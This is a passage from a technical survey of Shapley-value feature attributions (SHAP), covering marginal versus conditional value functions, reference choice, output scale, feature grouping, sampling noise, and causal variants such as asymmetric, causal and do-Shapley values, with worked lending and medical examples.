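Filling in absent features without regard to the present ones can produce combinations that never occur. Kumar and colleagues describe a data set in which the third feature is the product of the first two. To evaluate the coalition of x₁ and x₂, the software keeps those two values and takes x₃ from another row, so x₃ is almost certainly not their product. No training example had such a combination, so the model's output may have little to do with anything it learned.

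*Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) calls marginal values "off-manifold" and conditional values "on-manifold". The manifold is roughly the set of feature combinations that can occur in the data. The paper illustrates the problem with off-manifold values using a handwritten digit. Pixels from other images replace the absent ones, so the resulting image doesn't show any digit.

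They also measured how often attributions were wrong for a model that detects outliers. They generated data with 20 features, each a noisy reading of the same hidden value, 0 or 1. In the outliers, which made up 1% of cases, the first five features reflected the opposite value. The model identified all the outliers, and a correct explanation of an outlier should give those five features the five largest attributions. Marginal values failed this test for a quarter of the outliers when there was very little noise, and for two thirds at the highest noise level. Conditional values failed far less often. The marginal values failed because of splicing. Mixing a case whose hidden value is 0 with one whose hidden value is 1 creates a new outlier, so the model flagged many of the inputs that were supposed to stand for ordinary cases.

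This is better evidence than Janzing and colleagues' experiments because the right answer comes from how the data were made, not from either formula. But Frye and colleagues knew the exact distribution of their data and could calculate the conditional values from it, which people with real data can't do.

The marginal version also makes it easier to hide what a model does. If the other features together determine a person's sex, a developer can compute sex from them instead of using the input for sex. The decisions stay the same, but the marginal attribution to sex becomes zero. Frye and colleagues trained a network on census data to predict whether people earn more than $50,000, then adjusted it with a penalty for depending on the input for sex. The original and adjusted networks agreed on 98.5% of the data. Averaged over the data, the marginal attribution to sex fell to zero, while the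 conditional attributions for the two networks were similar. Kumar and colleagues describe a more deliberate method from Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminate against real applicants but behave differently on the unrealistic inputs that SHAP generates, so that the explanations look fair.

Sundararajan and Najmi use a similar situation to argue for the opposite conclusion. Suppose fairness requires that a model not use some feature, and the model doesn't use it. The feature's conditional attribution may still be large and lead an auditor to believe that the model is sensitive to it. Both sides describe the numbers correctly. The marginal attribution is zero because the network doesn't use the input for sex, while the conditional attribution isn't zero because someone's sex carries information about the network's output. An auditor might reasonably want to know both, but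 neither is enough to establish whether the decisions are fair.

When a model is very accurate, Shapley values based on the conditional v(S) also describe how well each feature predicts the outcome, whatever formula the model uses. This is because, if f gives the true probability of an outcome for every case, v(S) is the probability of that outcome given only the features in S. Frye and colleagues checked this with a random forest that predicted whether people had taken LSD from their use of ten other drugs. They trained another 1,024 forests, one for each subset of the ten, and calculated Shapley values from the forests' accuracy. These agreed with the average conditional Shapley values for the original forest, which they calculated without retraining it.

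### Kumar's dilemma and the duplicated feature

Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the two versions a "catch-22". The marginal version relies on inputs that can't occur, and the conditional version requires a model of how all the features are related. With d features, this means estimating a separate distribution for each of 2^d coalitions.

One shortcut is to average the model's output over the training cases that match the explained case on the present features. Sundararajan and Najmi show that this can give every feature the same attribution, even features the model ignores. If each of a patient's feature values occurs nowhere else in the data, any one of them is enough to pick out that patient. The first feature added then gets the whole difference from the average output, and averaging over all orders makes the attributions equal. They tested the method on a linear model of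 diabetes progression, using data on 442 patients. The model used only three of the ten features, but after they added a tiny amount of noise to the data, all ten got identical attributions. Treating nearby values as matches helps, but it is unclear how near they should be.

Even with perfect estimates, someone still has to decide which features to include. Kumar and colleagues consider what happens when one feature duplicates another. Suppose the lender buys a second credit report that always agrees with the first. The approved applicant previously got 0.375 each for her income and her record. With the second report as a third feature, her conditional values are 0.417 for income and 0.167 for each report. The second report adds no new information about her, but her income now appears two and a half times as important as the first report. Even together, the two reports get only 0.333. Income's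 average rises because it is now more likely to be added after a report, when it contributes 0.5 instead of 0.25.

The marginal version handles the duplicate differently depending on how the lender uses it:

| Value function and lender | Income | First report | Second report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional, either lender | 0.417 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| Marginal, lender reads only the first report | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0 |
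| Marginal, lender requires both reports to be clean | 0.333 | 0.208 | 0.208 |

The two lenders make the same decision about every real applicant. They would differ only over an applicant with one clean report and one bad one, and no such applicant exists. The marginal values depend on how a lender would treat that hypothetical applicant. Whether the analyst lists the second report as a feature affects the conditional values.

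Kumar and colleagues point out that if one feature is a sensitive trait and another is a perfect proxy for it, two auditors of the same model can get different attributions because only one of them included the proxy. Chen and colleagues show the effect in real data. They fitted a linear model to a health survey of 25,535 people, predicting death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. When they added body mass index to the features to explain, it received conditional attributions even though the model didn't use it, and the other features' attributions shrank.

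The choice of features also explains a puzzling claim by Sundararajan and Najmi, that conditional values violate additivity. In their example, one function uses only y and another uses only x. They count one feature for each function but two for the sum, and the attributions for the two functions don't add up to the attributions for the sum. The attributions do add up if we count both features for all three functions.

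### True to the model or true to the data

Kumar and colleagues conclude from these difficulties that Shapley values are ill-suited as a general measure of feature importance. Chen and colleagues conclude, more mildly, that the right version depends on the purpose. Marginal values, which are "true to the model", suit people who want to know about a particular model, while conditional values, which are "true to the data", suit people who use the model only as a tool for studying the world.

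Their example of the first purpose is a bank. They trained a logistic regression on loans from the lending site LendingClub and ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value. Then they set the top features to the population average, one after another, up to ten. The predicted odds of default fell much further when they followed the marginal ranking than the conditional one. This result was guaranteed, because in such a model a feature's marginal value is exactly how much the log odds change when that feature moves to its average. The experiment still fairly illustrates the problem with the conditional ranking, which can lead an applicant to change features that the bank's model doesn't use.

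For the other purpose, they used the measured activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of those genes, plus noise. They then fitted a Lasso model, which tends to keep only a few features from each correlated group. Ranking the genes by conditional values recovered more of the 40 than ranking by marginal values, because conditional values assigned some credit to relevant genes that the model had dropped.

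However, an elastic net, a similar model that spreads its weights over correlated features, gave about the same benefit with marginal values. Fitting it took seconds, while preparing the conditional calculation took six hours on a laptop. So even for someone who wants to be true to the data, it may be better to change the model than the value function.

Chen and colleagues' distinction is useful, but it doesn't resolve the dilemma. A marginal value reflects the model's behaviour on impossible inputs as well as possible ones, and the outlier detector shows that the impossible ones can outweigh the possible ones. The marginal version still seems better for the refused applicant, who wants to know what the lender's model responded to, at least when the model is simple enough to behave sensibly on odd combinations. An auditor looking for proxies has more reason to use the conditional version,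 although Chen and colleagues note that ordinary correlation analysis can also find them. If the features are independent, or if someone can rewrite the model in terms of independent factors, the two versions give the same values.

### What SHAP computes

SHAP has mixed the two versions from the start. In 2017, Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with the conditional value function. Because that function is hard to calculate, they approximated it by assuming that the features are independent, which turns it into the marginal one. Janzing and colleagues consider the marginal function the correct one, and they wrote their paper partly to discourage others from "improving" SHAP with more accurate conditional estimates.

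For models built from decision trees, the SHAP package's documentation describes a default setting called "auto", which uses the marginal version if the user supplies background data and a "path-dependent" method if not. This setting replaced the marginal version as the default in release 0.47, which SHAP's *Release notes* (2026) date to March 2025. The documentation cites Janzing and colleagues in support of the marginal option, yet the same entry still states that SHAP values "rely on conditional expectations".

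The path-dependent method needs no background data, because it uses the number of training cases that went down each path of a tree. Researchers disagree about whether it is a conditional or a marginal method. Kumar and colleagues classify it as conditional, but note that it isn't designed to credit features the trees don't use. Frye and colleagues found that its results for the LSD data roughly followed the marginal values, except that the most predictive feature got more credit and the others somewhat less. They explained this difference by the way trees are built, since the most predictive features tend to come first.

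For linear models, SHAP can calculate the marginal version or one that accounts for correlations. According to SHAP's *Math behind LinearExplainer with correlation feature perturbation*, the second option is the conditional version under the assumption that the features are normally distributed. SHAP also has an "Impute" option, which estimates the absent features from the present ones. The tree explainer in another package, shapiq, is path-dependent by default, so someone who explains a tree model with background data in SHAP and then repeats the analysis in shapiq may get different Shapley values for the same prediction.

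## Compared with what is the output being explained?

An attribution divides up the difference between an output and a reference output. It therefore answers the question "why this output rather than the reference?", and someone has to choose the reference.

Miller's survey *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) found the same form in everyday explanations. In its example, Elizabeth opens a door. Someone who asks why may be wondering why she didn't leave it closed, why she didn't open the window, or why Michael didn't open the door. The event that happened is the "fact", and the alternative, which people often leave unstated, is the "foil".

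The philosopher Peter Lipton held that a sensible foil shares most of its history with the fact, so that the differences stand out. His Difference Condition, which Miller quotes in *Contrastive Explanation* (2018), requires an explanation to cite a cause of the fact that has no counterpart in the foil's history. These explanations are usually easier to give than complete ones because they can leave out what the two histories share.

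Attributions against a single reference case work similarly, with inputs in place of histories: a feature on which the two cases agree gets 0. (Lipton's condition concerns the causes of events, though, whereas an attribution only compares numbers fed into a model.)

### One comparison at a time

Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, used this idea to take attributions apart. They proved that a marginal Shapley value is an average of Baseline Shapley values, one for each reference case:

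φᵢ(x) = E_r[ φᵢ(x, r) ]

Here φᵢ(x, r) is feature i's Baseline Shapley value against the single reference case r. The proof uses linearity, since the marginal value function is an average over reference cases.

The lender's reference population contains four equally common kinds of people, so the refused applicant's attribution is an average of four comparisons:

| Compared with someone who has | Their output | Her low income | Her clean record |
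|---|---|---|---|
| high income, clean record | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| high income, bad record | 0 | −1/2 | +1/2 |
| low income, clean record | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| low income, bad record | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 1/4 | −3/8 | +1/8 |

All the credit for her clean record comes from comparisons with people who have high incomes and bad records, whom the lender also refuses. Giving such a person her clean record first gets them approved, and then giving them her low income gets them refused again. In the other order, they are refused at every step. If she wants to know why the lender refused her when it approved others, only the top row is relevant, and there income accounts for the whole difference.

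Conditional Shapley values don't break down in this way, because the people who supply the missing values change with each coalition.

An average can also hide large attributions that cancel out. Merrick and Taly trained a model to predict hourly bike rentals and explained a prediction of 210 bikes. The hour of the day got an average attribution of 3 bikes, compared with 47 for the temperature. Yet the hour had the largest attribution in over 60% of the individual comparisons, positive in some and negative in others.

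They therefore recommend checking the spread before relying on the mean, and they tried grouping reference cases that produce similar attributions. In one example, a model gave a well-educated person a low chance of earning over $50,000. Education had an average attribution of −0.01, but it was −0.47 against 2% of the reference cases and +0.08 against another 28%. More than half of the reference cases were so similar to this person that no feature's average attribution against them exceeded 0.02 in either direction.

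### Choosing whom to compare with

Merrick and Taly conclude that the person asking should choose a reference that fits their question, instead of leaving the choice to the software as a technical detail. In their example, grading software gives a student's work a B+. The natural comparison is with work that got an A−, the next grade up, not with the whole class.

*We need to explain our explanations* (Pliatsika, 2026) also compares the same student with people who got an F. Suppose the student scored 88, while A− students average 91 and F students average 50. The attributions have to add up to −3 against the A− students and +38 against the F students. The quality of the student's sources might lower the score in the first comparison and raise it in the second, and both descriptions would be accurate. But the comparison with F students explains why the work didn't fail, which is of little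 use to a student who hoped for an A−.

Changing the comparison group can have a modest effect on real data. Merrick and Taly explained why a high-income LendingClub borrower, with a predicted 28% chance of default, would likely be rejected. When the borrower was compared with all applicants, recently opened accounts had an attribution of 0.10, while credit score, income and debt ratio each had 0.00. Against accepted applicants, recent accounts still had the largest attribution, at 0.11, but the other three features became minor reasons, at 0.02 or 0.03.

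The main reason can also change with the comparison. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, discuss the reasons American lenders give for refusing credit. Official guidance on the relevant rule, Regulation B, describes comparing an applicant with those at or slightly above the passing score, or with all applicants. One refused applicant in the paper's simulation had a recent serious delinquency and was using 53% of the available revolving credit. Delinquency contributed most to the gap in scores between this applicant and a broad sample of people who had only just passed. When the same model and the same applicant's record were used with a comparison group who had only just passed but had more similar delinquency histories, revolving credit contributed most, because that group was using 27% on average.

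Lipton's advice to choose a foil with a similar history would favour naming revolving credit. But it would be odd to tell someone with a serious delinquency that the delinquency wasn't the main problem.

Other references are irrelevant. Some methods draw each absent feature's value uniformly from its whole range. When Merrick and Taly did this for the well-educated person, nearly all of the attribution went to having no capital gains, because almost every reference case drawn this way had some. But over 90% of people in the actual data have none.

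### How far Shapley values answer contrastive questions

Kumar and colleagues accept that Shapley values can be read as contrastive explanations but doubt that they give the contrasts people want. When the reference is a whole population, the question is "Why f(x) rather than the average of f?", and there may be no real case with the average output. The lender's average is 0.25, but every applicant gets either 0 or 1, so nobody expects 0.25. Merrick and Taly avoid this problem by comparing with real reference cases, although their comparisons still rely on the marginal version's impossible combinations of feature values.

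Kumar and colleagues also object to averaging over orders. Each contribution in the average is a small contrast, and people are more selective about contrasts. In an example from Miller's survey, either of two mutations makes a beetle's wings grow longer than normal, but only at certain temperatures. People prefer to explain the long wings by the temperature, because it was necessary and neither mutation was. If we compare a beetle that has both mutations and lives at such a temperature with one that has neither and lives at an ordinary temperature, a Shapley attribution instead gives 2/3 of the credit to the temperature and 1/6 to each mutation.

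A better reference here is a beetle with the same mutations at an ordinary temperature, because the temperature then gets all the credit. But the credit is split again whenever the reference differs in several features that interact. Kumar and colleagues add that even with a desirable reference, the values can't be read as advice. If an applicant with a low income and a bad record compares herself with an approved neighbour, each feature may get −1/2 even though she would still be rejected after changing only one of them.

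### Which output, and on which scale?

Pliatsika argues that an attribution is mathematically underspecified until four parameters are stated: the reference data, the output to explain, the list of features, and the way of filling in absent features. The marginal and conditional versions differ in the last of these. Two attributions for the same prediction may therefore differ because they were computed to answer different questions.

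Changing the output is different from changing the reference. An analyst who wants to know why the B+ student didn't get an A− could use A− students as the reference, so that the replacement values come from their work. Or the analyst could explain a new output that is 1 for an A− and 0 for any other grade, so that the attributions reflect only changes into or out of an A−.

Pliatsika changes both the output and the reference in an invented example about auditions for a survival show, where the outcome depends on muscle mass, height and gender. A woman with a muscle score of 91 and a height score of 47 gets a "no", and her agent wants to know why she didn't get a "maybe". With the model's ordinary output and the whole training set as the reference, muscle mass is the most important feature. When the output is whether someone gets a "maybe" and the reference is people who got one, muscle mass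 contributes nothing and gender becomes the main reason.

The rules behind the data support this answer to the agent's question. Everyone with a muscle score above 50 and up to 100 gets a "maybe", except women with a height score of 50 or less. A man with her scores would have made the waiting list. But Pliatsika changed the output and the reference together, so the example doesn't show how much each change contributed.

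With many classifiers, one can also choose whether to explain a probability p or its log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). Log-odds stretch out the ends of the probability scale. Going from 0 to 1 in log-odds raises the probability from 50% to 73%, while going from 3 to 4 raises it only from 95% to 98%. In a logistic regression, changing a feature by a given amount always has the same effect on the log-odds, but its effect on the probability depends on the other features.

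Even the sign of an attribution can depend on the scale of the output. Suppose a model has one feature and gives three equally common types of applicant log-odds of repayment of −2, 2 and 9, which average 3. As probabilities these are 12%, 88% and nearly 100%, which average 67%. Because there is only one feature, its attribution is the output minus the average, so the middle type gets −1 in log-odds and +0.21 in probability.

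Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, derived disagreements like this for models with two features and found that the most important feature can also differ. They also considered attributions for the final yes-or-no decision, which jump at the threshold, so two almost identical applicants can get very different explanations. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) gives an example where the two scales rank one model's features differently across a whole data set.

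Most people find probabilities easier to understand than log-odds, but attributions on the probability scale are compressed when a model is very confident. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) therefore uses log-odds, a standard option in SHAP, for decision models whose top probability often exceeds 95%.

Even after choosing to explain the output in log-odds, we have to choose whether the value function averages the log-odds directly or averages the probabilities and converts the result to log-odds. The two can give different answers. In an example from Sudjianto and Burakov, the log-odds are equally likely to be 0 or 4. Their average is 2, but the average probability is 74%, which corresponds to log-odds of 1.05.

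### Which features?

Adding a duplicate credit report changed the lender's attributions. Merging or coarsening features can change them too, though there are often good reasons to do it. For example, Pliatsika mentions combining systolic and diastolic pressure into a single "blood pressure" feature, since medical treatment usually affects both.

Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, studied what happens when an analyst groups ages into ranges. They imagine Ann, a 30-year-old whom a lender wrongly turns down. Ann is unusually young compared with the other people in the lender's data, so her age looks important. If her age is recorded as "below 50", it becomes ordinary and looks much less important. Grouping removes differences between the case and its references, and an attribution divides credit only among those differences.

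For one person in US census data, grouping age into 12 ranges of equal width moved age from the most important feature to the fifth most important, with the model unchanged. In other tests, the rank of age shifted by as many as 20 places, but Hwang and colleagues retrained the model on the grouped ages for those tests, so some of the shift may come from the retraining.

They also showed how a company could exploit this. They kept the model fixed and searched for age ranges that would make age look as unimportant as possible. Similarly, in a model that predicts public health insurance coverage, putting White and Black people into one category brought the importance of race close to zero. The manipulation is imperfect, because when they used only two age ranges on the income data, the attributions for about 11% of people no longer added up to the model's original decision.

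### Disagreement that is only noise

Some explanations disagree even when they answer the same question. Using every available reference case takes a lot of computing, so analysts often use a random sample of about 100. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how much explanations vary between runs. In one set of tests, they kept the trained model fixed and explained each person five times, with a new sample of 100 reference cases each time. In another, they kept the explainer's settings fixed and retrained the model with different random seeds. They used five kinds of model, from decision trees to neural networks, and four main data sets, two on credit and one each on income and diabetes.

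With the model fixed, the attributions changed little, but their order often changed. For a neural network called FT-Transformer, the three most important features differed between two runs in 24% to 30% of comparisons on three of the data sets, and in 49% on the fourth, a set of 45,000 credit records called Give Me Some Credit. The single most important feature differed in 43% of comparisons on Give Me Some Credit, but in about 5% on the diabetes data and the smaller credit data set.

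In one extreme case from the smaller credit data set, two of the five runs shared no top-three features for an applicant with a predicted 94% chance of being a bad risk. For the median applicant in that data set, three features made the top three in at least four of the five runs.

Disagreement about the top three features falls as the reference sample grows. On Give Me Some Credit, it fell from 49% to 19% with 1,600 reference cases. On the diabetes data, it fell to about zero when the reference was the whole training set. On the smaller credit data set, roughly 9% to 13% remained for the neural networks even with that reference. SHAP's sampling also adds randomness, because 16 features form 65,536 coalitions and SHAP evaluated only about a thousand of them. Hwang and colleagues couldn't fully separate this randomness from the effect of the choice of reference cases. On the two small data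 sets, retraining the model generally caused more disagreement than rerunning the explainer, but on the two large ones it caused less.

Random samples from the same population all estimate the same attribution, so disagreement between them is noise. Merrick and Taly's breakdown treats the attribution as an average over N reference cases, so this noise can be measured by the standard error, which is the standard deviation across those cases divided by √N. With 100 reference cases, the hour of the day in the bike example had an attribution of −10, with a 95% confidence interval from −36 to 15. Noise that only swaps the ranks of two nearly equal features may not matter much to an analyst who sees the numbers, but it matters more to an applicant who sees only a list of the top three.

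Making an explanation more stable may also change what it explains. SHAP users can summarise the reference data with a small set of typical cases found by clustering, instead of drawing a random sample. On the Give Me Some Credit dataset, this made repeated runs agree much more often, but 78% to 90% of the explanations had different top three features from those based on the full training data. Hwang and colleagues point out that the clustered summary is a different reference, so attributions based on it estimate a different quantity.

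### Stating the question along with the answer

Pliatsika's remedy is to publish the settings with the numbers on a "Shapley Card", inspired by the model cards that developers use to document machine-learning models. For the refused applicant, a card might look like this:

| Entry | What it tells the reader | Refused applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Why someone made this explanation | To tell her why the lender refused her when it approved others |
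| Case | Whom it is about | An applicant with a low income and a clean record |
| Model | How the lender decides | Approval requires a high income and a clean record |
| Target | Which output it explains | The decision, 1 or 0 |
| Reference | Whom it compares her with | Approved applicants |
| Attributes | Which features share the credit | Income and credit record |
| Assumptions | How the software fills in absent features | From a random approved applicant (marginal version) |
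| Other | Whether the numbers are estimates, and how large the error is | Exact |

With these settings, her income gets −1 and her record gets 0. If we changed only the reference, to all applicants, her income would get −3/8 and her record +1/8.

Some researchers would prefer a single standard configuration, typically the marginal version with the whole training set as the reference. This would make models easier to compare, and readers would not need a list of parameters. Pliatsika replies that standardizing the configuration also fixes the question being answered, which may not be the one the person asked. *Shapley Explanations* likewise holds that the reference distribution should fit the question.

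The age and race experiments give one reason to standardise the settings, since a company that can choose them can pick ones that make its model look better. A card discloses the choice, but readers still can't see what other settings would have shown. The best approach might be to require fixed settings for audits and let the people affected ask for other comparisons.

Even with a complete causal model of how the data arose, someone would still have to decide whom to compare the applicant with and which output to explain. This counts against the view that such a model would single out one correct attribution, and that attributions differ only because researchers don't have one. Pliatsika does agree that causal knowledge helps in deciding how to fill in absent features.

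## Do attributions show causes in the world?

A feature can matter to a model even if changing it would not change the outcome, as with the barometer. Suppose a company has a model that predicts which customers will renew their subscriptions. A manager who wants more renewals might try to change the features with large attributions.

SHAP's own documentation warns against this. Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues, in *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, simulated 10,000 customers and trained a model to predict renewals from eight features, such as each customer's discount and the number of bugs the customer reported. Because they had written the simulation, they could find a feature's true effect by rerunning it with that feature fixed at different values. These are their results for five of the features:

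| Feature | What the SHAP values show | True effect on renewal |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs reported | More reports raise the prediction | None |
| Discount | Larger discounts lower the prediction | Small and positive |
| Advertising spend | More spending raises the prediction | None |
| Sales calls | More calls raise the prediction | Positive, and larger than the SHAP values suggest |
| Regional economy | A better economy raises the prediction | Positive, much as the SHAP values suggest |

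If the manager treated the SHAP values as advice, the company would introduce bugs, withdraw discounts and buy more advertising. Yet the values describe the model correctly, and the model predicts renewals well. Customers who report more bugs renew more often, so bug reports are useful for forecasting revenue.

### Hidden causes and overlapping features

Bug reports and discounts both mislead because the model has no information about how much each customer needs the product. Customers who need it more use it more, so they run into more bugs. They are also more likely to report bugs and to renew. Salespeople offer larger discounts to customers who seem less interested, and many of those customers leave anyway. Need is therefore a hidden confounder, an unmeasured cause of both the feature and renewal. In the simulation's formula, a one-point rise in need (about one standard deviation) adds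 about seven times as much to the log-odds of renewal as the largest possible discount, so differences in need hide the discount's real benefit.

Advertising has a different problem, because the model has all the information it needs to predict renewals without it. The simulated company spends more on advertising to customers who use the product a lot, and more again just after an upgrade. Heavy use and recent upgrades both lead to renewals, but advertising has no effect on them. Advertising spend is still a convenient predictor because it combines the two real causes in a single number. The software that fitted the model favours simple models, so the model relied on that number.

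Sales calls help, partly by leading to further interactions with the customer. Because the model also has a feature for interactions, its SHAP values attribute much of the calls' effect to that feature. When Dillon and colleagues trained a model on sales calls alone, its SHAP values came closer to the true effect.

The attributions to the economy correctly reflect its effect because, in this simulation, the economy is independent of the other features and of the hidden causes. This independence is roughly the condition for reading any attribution causally, provided the model also fits well. Analysts can use data to check whether a feature is independent of the other measured features, but they need knowledge of the subject to judge whether it is independent of unmeasured causes. Features that meet both conditions are uncommon unless someone sets them at random. If the company handed out discounts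 by lottery, the attributions to discounts would reflect their effect much better.

Statistical methods can sometimes recover the effect without an experiment. Dillon and colleagues used double machine learning, which predicts advertising spend and renewal separately from the other features, then checks whether the unexplained parts of the two are correlated. It correctly found no evidence that advertising had an effect (p = 0.85). But it estimated that discounts had a large negative effect, because it can't adjust for a need that nobody measured.

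### Features that only cancel noise

Bug reports don't cause renewals, but they are associated with them. A feature can also get a large attribution when it has no association with the outcome on its own. *Explainable AI needs formal notions of explanation correctness* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) discusses such features, called suppressor variables, which help a model remove noise from another feature.

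One of their examples is a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Since normal blood pressure changes with age, a model may need a patient's age to interpret the reading. To put invented numbers on this, suppose normal pressure is 100 plus half the person's age, and the risk of disease depends only on how far someone is above normal. A good risk score is then

f = pressure − 100 − age/2

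If the average age is 40, a 60-year-old patient gets a marginal attribution of −10 for age. This describes the model correctly, since entering a higher age with the same pressure lowers the score. But old age doesn't protect anyone from this disease. If the patient were ten years older, normal ageing would also raise their pressure by 5, and neither the score nor the risk would change.

Haufe and colleagues reduce the problem to x₁ = y − x₂, where x₂ is independent of the outcome y. A model that adds the two features recovers y perfectly. If both features have a mean of zero, the marginal attribution to x₂ is x₂. The conditional value function also gives x₂ an attribution, which is x₁/4 + x₂/2 if y and x₂ are normally distributed with equal variance. Removing x₂ would make the predictions worse, so a test that checks attributions by deleting features would confirm that x₂ matters to the model,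 even though x₂ by itself contains no information about y.

This makes audits harder, because a large attribution to sex could mean that a model treats men and women differently for no good reason, or that it is correcting a laboratory value whose normal range differs between the sexes. Haufe and colleagues point out that one can't tell which is true from the formula, because the same weights would have a completely different function if the features were independent.

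### Building in what causes what

The causal argument for marginal values applies the intervention to the numbers entered into a model. Several researchers have instead applied it to the features in the world, so the value function becomes

v(S) = E[ f(X) | do(X_S = x_S) ]

Here the features in the coalition take their actual values, and all the others respond as they would in reality.

Suppose a lender's score equals an applicant's savings, f = x₂, and the other feature, x₁, is pay. Both are measured as differences from the average, in thousands of dollars. Each extra $1,000 in pay raises savings by *a* thousand dollars, with *a* = 0.5. One applicant earns $20,000 more than average and has saved $12,000 more than average (x₁ = 20, x₂ = 12). Someone with her pay would typically have saved $10,000 more than average.

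| Features present | Marginal v | Causal v |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| pay | 0 | a x₁ = 10 |
| savings | x₂ = 12 | x₂ = 12 |
| both | x₂ = 12 | x₂ = 12 |

The two value functions differ only when pay is present alone. Different methods then give these attributions:

| Method | Pay | Savings |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0 | x₂ = 12 |
| Causal | a x₁/2 = 5 | x₂ − a x₁/2 = 7 |
| Asymmetric | a x₁ = 10 | x₂ − a x₁ = 2 |
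| Causal, if the arrow runs from x₂ to x₁ | 0 | x₂ = 12 |

The marginal values describe the lender's form. Nothing the applicant writes under "pay" affects her score, so pay gets nothing.

The causal values come from the method in *Causal Shapley Values*, which averages over both orders as usual. When pay comes first, savings rise with it and the score goes up by 10, which leaves 2 for savings. When savings come first, the score goes up by 12 and pay adds nothing. The averages are 5 for pay and 7 for savings, but neither is the effect of a change that anyone could make. With average pay, she would have saved 10 less and scored 10 lower. With average savings and the same pay, she would have scored 12 lower. Pay gets only half of its real effect because savings also share the credit.

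*Asymmetric Shapley values*, by Frye, Rowat and Feige, drops the symmetry axiom, which makes it possible to count only the orders in which causes come before their effects. Pay then gets the whole 10. Savings gets 2, for the amount she saved beyond what is typical for her pay. Reading that 2 as the effect of her savings on the score would be a mistake.

To reverse the arrow, suppose x₁ is her holiday spending, which her savings make possible. Making her spend more on holidays wouldn't increase her savings, so x₁ has no effect on the score and the causal values return to (0, 12). The data could look the same as before, with the same averages and correlation. Conditional Shapley values use only the data and the model, so they would be (5, 7) either way. The causal values change only because the analyst assumed a different arrow.

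### Which set of numbers is better?

*Causal Shapley Values* compares the methods on a model of bike rentals in Washington, D.C. The model predicted 6,117 rentals for a day in October and 6,241 for a day in December, when the temperature was about 13 degrees on both days. Marginal values were nearly the same for the two predictions, with most of the weight on temperature. Asymmetric values put most of the weight on the season. Causal values gave weight to both and differed between the two days, which fits the idea that 13 degrees is cool for October but mild for December.

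The argument for preferring the causal values here is that people explain an event by comparing it with what would have been normal. But the researchers didn't test any explanations on people, and they note that people also tend to blame the root cause when events form a chain in time, which favours the asymmetric values. The example shows that the methods differ but can't show which is right.

Asymmetric values have a clear technical weakness. Suppose a model outputs 1 when exactly one of two independent yes-or-no features is "yes". When the output is 1, each feature gets 1/4. If an analyst then draws an arrow from the first feature to the second, even though the first has no effect on it, the asymmetric values change to 0 and 1/2, while the causal values stay at 1/4 each. Frye and colleagues also use the conditional value function, so a feature can get credit just because it shares a hidden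 cause with a later one.

In exchange, the asymmetric method requires much less knowledge. In one experiment, Frye and colleagues trained a network on census data to predict whether people earn more than $50,000. They assumed only that age, sex, race and native country come before the other features, such as marital status and occupation. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, because it helps predict many of the later features.

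In their best example, they simulated a college that admitted 62% of men and 38% of women, only because women applied more often to the competitive department. Reversing the earlier order, they counted only orders in which department comes before gender. Gender's value was then what it adds once the department is known, which was zero. In a second simulation, men at the college also recommended other men, which the data didn't record, and gender's value was clearly different from zero. Ordinary Shapley values gave gender some credit in both simulations, so they couldn't distinguish the two. The asymmetric order works well here because it reflects a judgement that the choice of department is an acceptable influence on admissions.

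In *Shapley Flow*, Wang, Wiens and Lundberg (2020) object to both methods. In their example, the season affects whether it rains and whether a sprinkler is on, and a model predicts slippery pavement from the sprinkler and whether the pavement is wet. Asymmetric values give the season all the credit, although turning off the sprinkler would change the prediction. Causal values make the season share its credit with the features it influences, so it looks less important only because those features are in the graph.

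Shapley Flow therefore gives credit to the arrows instead of the features. For the applicant, we can add a third item for everything besides pay that affects savings. The arrow from pay to savings then gets 10, the arrow from the other influences to savings gets 2, and the arrow from savings to the score gets 12. Cutting the diagram just before the score gives the marginal values, 0 and 12. Cutting it just after the root causes gives 10 and 2, which match the asymmetric values. On this view, the two methods differ in where they take "the model" to begin. Wang and colleagues' diagram shows both sets of values, though with dozens of features it would be much harder to read than a list.

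### Explaining the real outcome

All of these methods explain the model's output. Another method, do-Shapley, uses the real outcome Y:

v(S) = E[ Y | do(X_S = x_S) ]

Jung and colleagues proposed do-Shapley values in 2022, and Parafita, Garriga and colleagues made them easier to compute in *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025). In their example, age, education and seniority affect an employee's salary, and education also affects seniority. To find the effect of a degree, they take the average salary of people with that degree at each age, then average over the ages in the whole population. The conditional value function would instead use the ages typical of people with the degree, even though getting a degree doesn't change someone's age. The marginal value function would ignore the effect of the degree on seniority.

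Do-Shapley gives exactly zero to any feature that has no chain of arrows leading to the outcome in the causal graph. In the subscriber simulation, it would therefore correctly give zero to bug reports and advertising. But it also requires that the effect of every coalition of features can be computed from the graph and the data. This is impossible for discounts because customers' need for the product is unmeasured, so do-Shapley fails for discounts, as double machine learning does.

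Computation is another obstacle, because Jung and colleagues' approach needed a separate formula for each coalition's effect. Parafita and colleagues instead train a single causal model that follows the graph and use it to simulate all the interventions. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) shows that checking each feature separately is enough to tell whether all the effects can be calculated.

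do-Shapley has nothing to offer when the features are effects of the outcome. For example, it gives blood glucose zero as an explanation of diabetes, because glucose is only a sign of the disease. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, wanted a measure that credits useful signs like this one but gives nothing to suppressors.

In their example, a patient eats breakfast before a glucose test. The reading is

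glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrates + 40 × diabetes + noise

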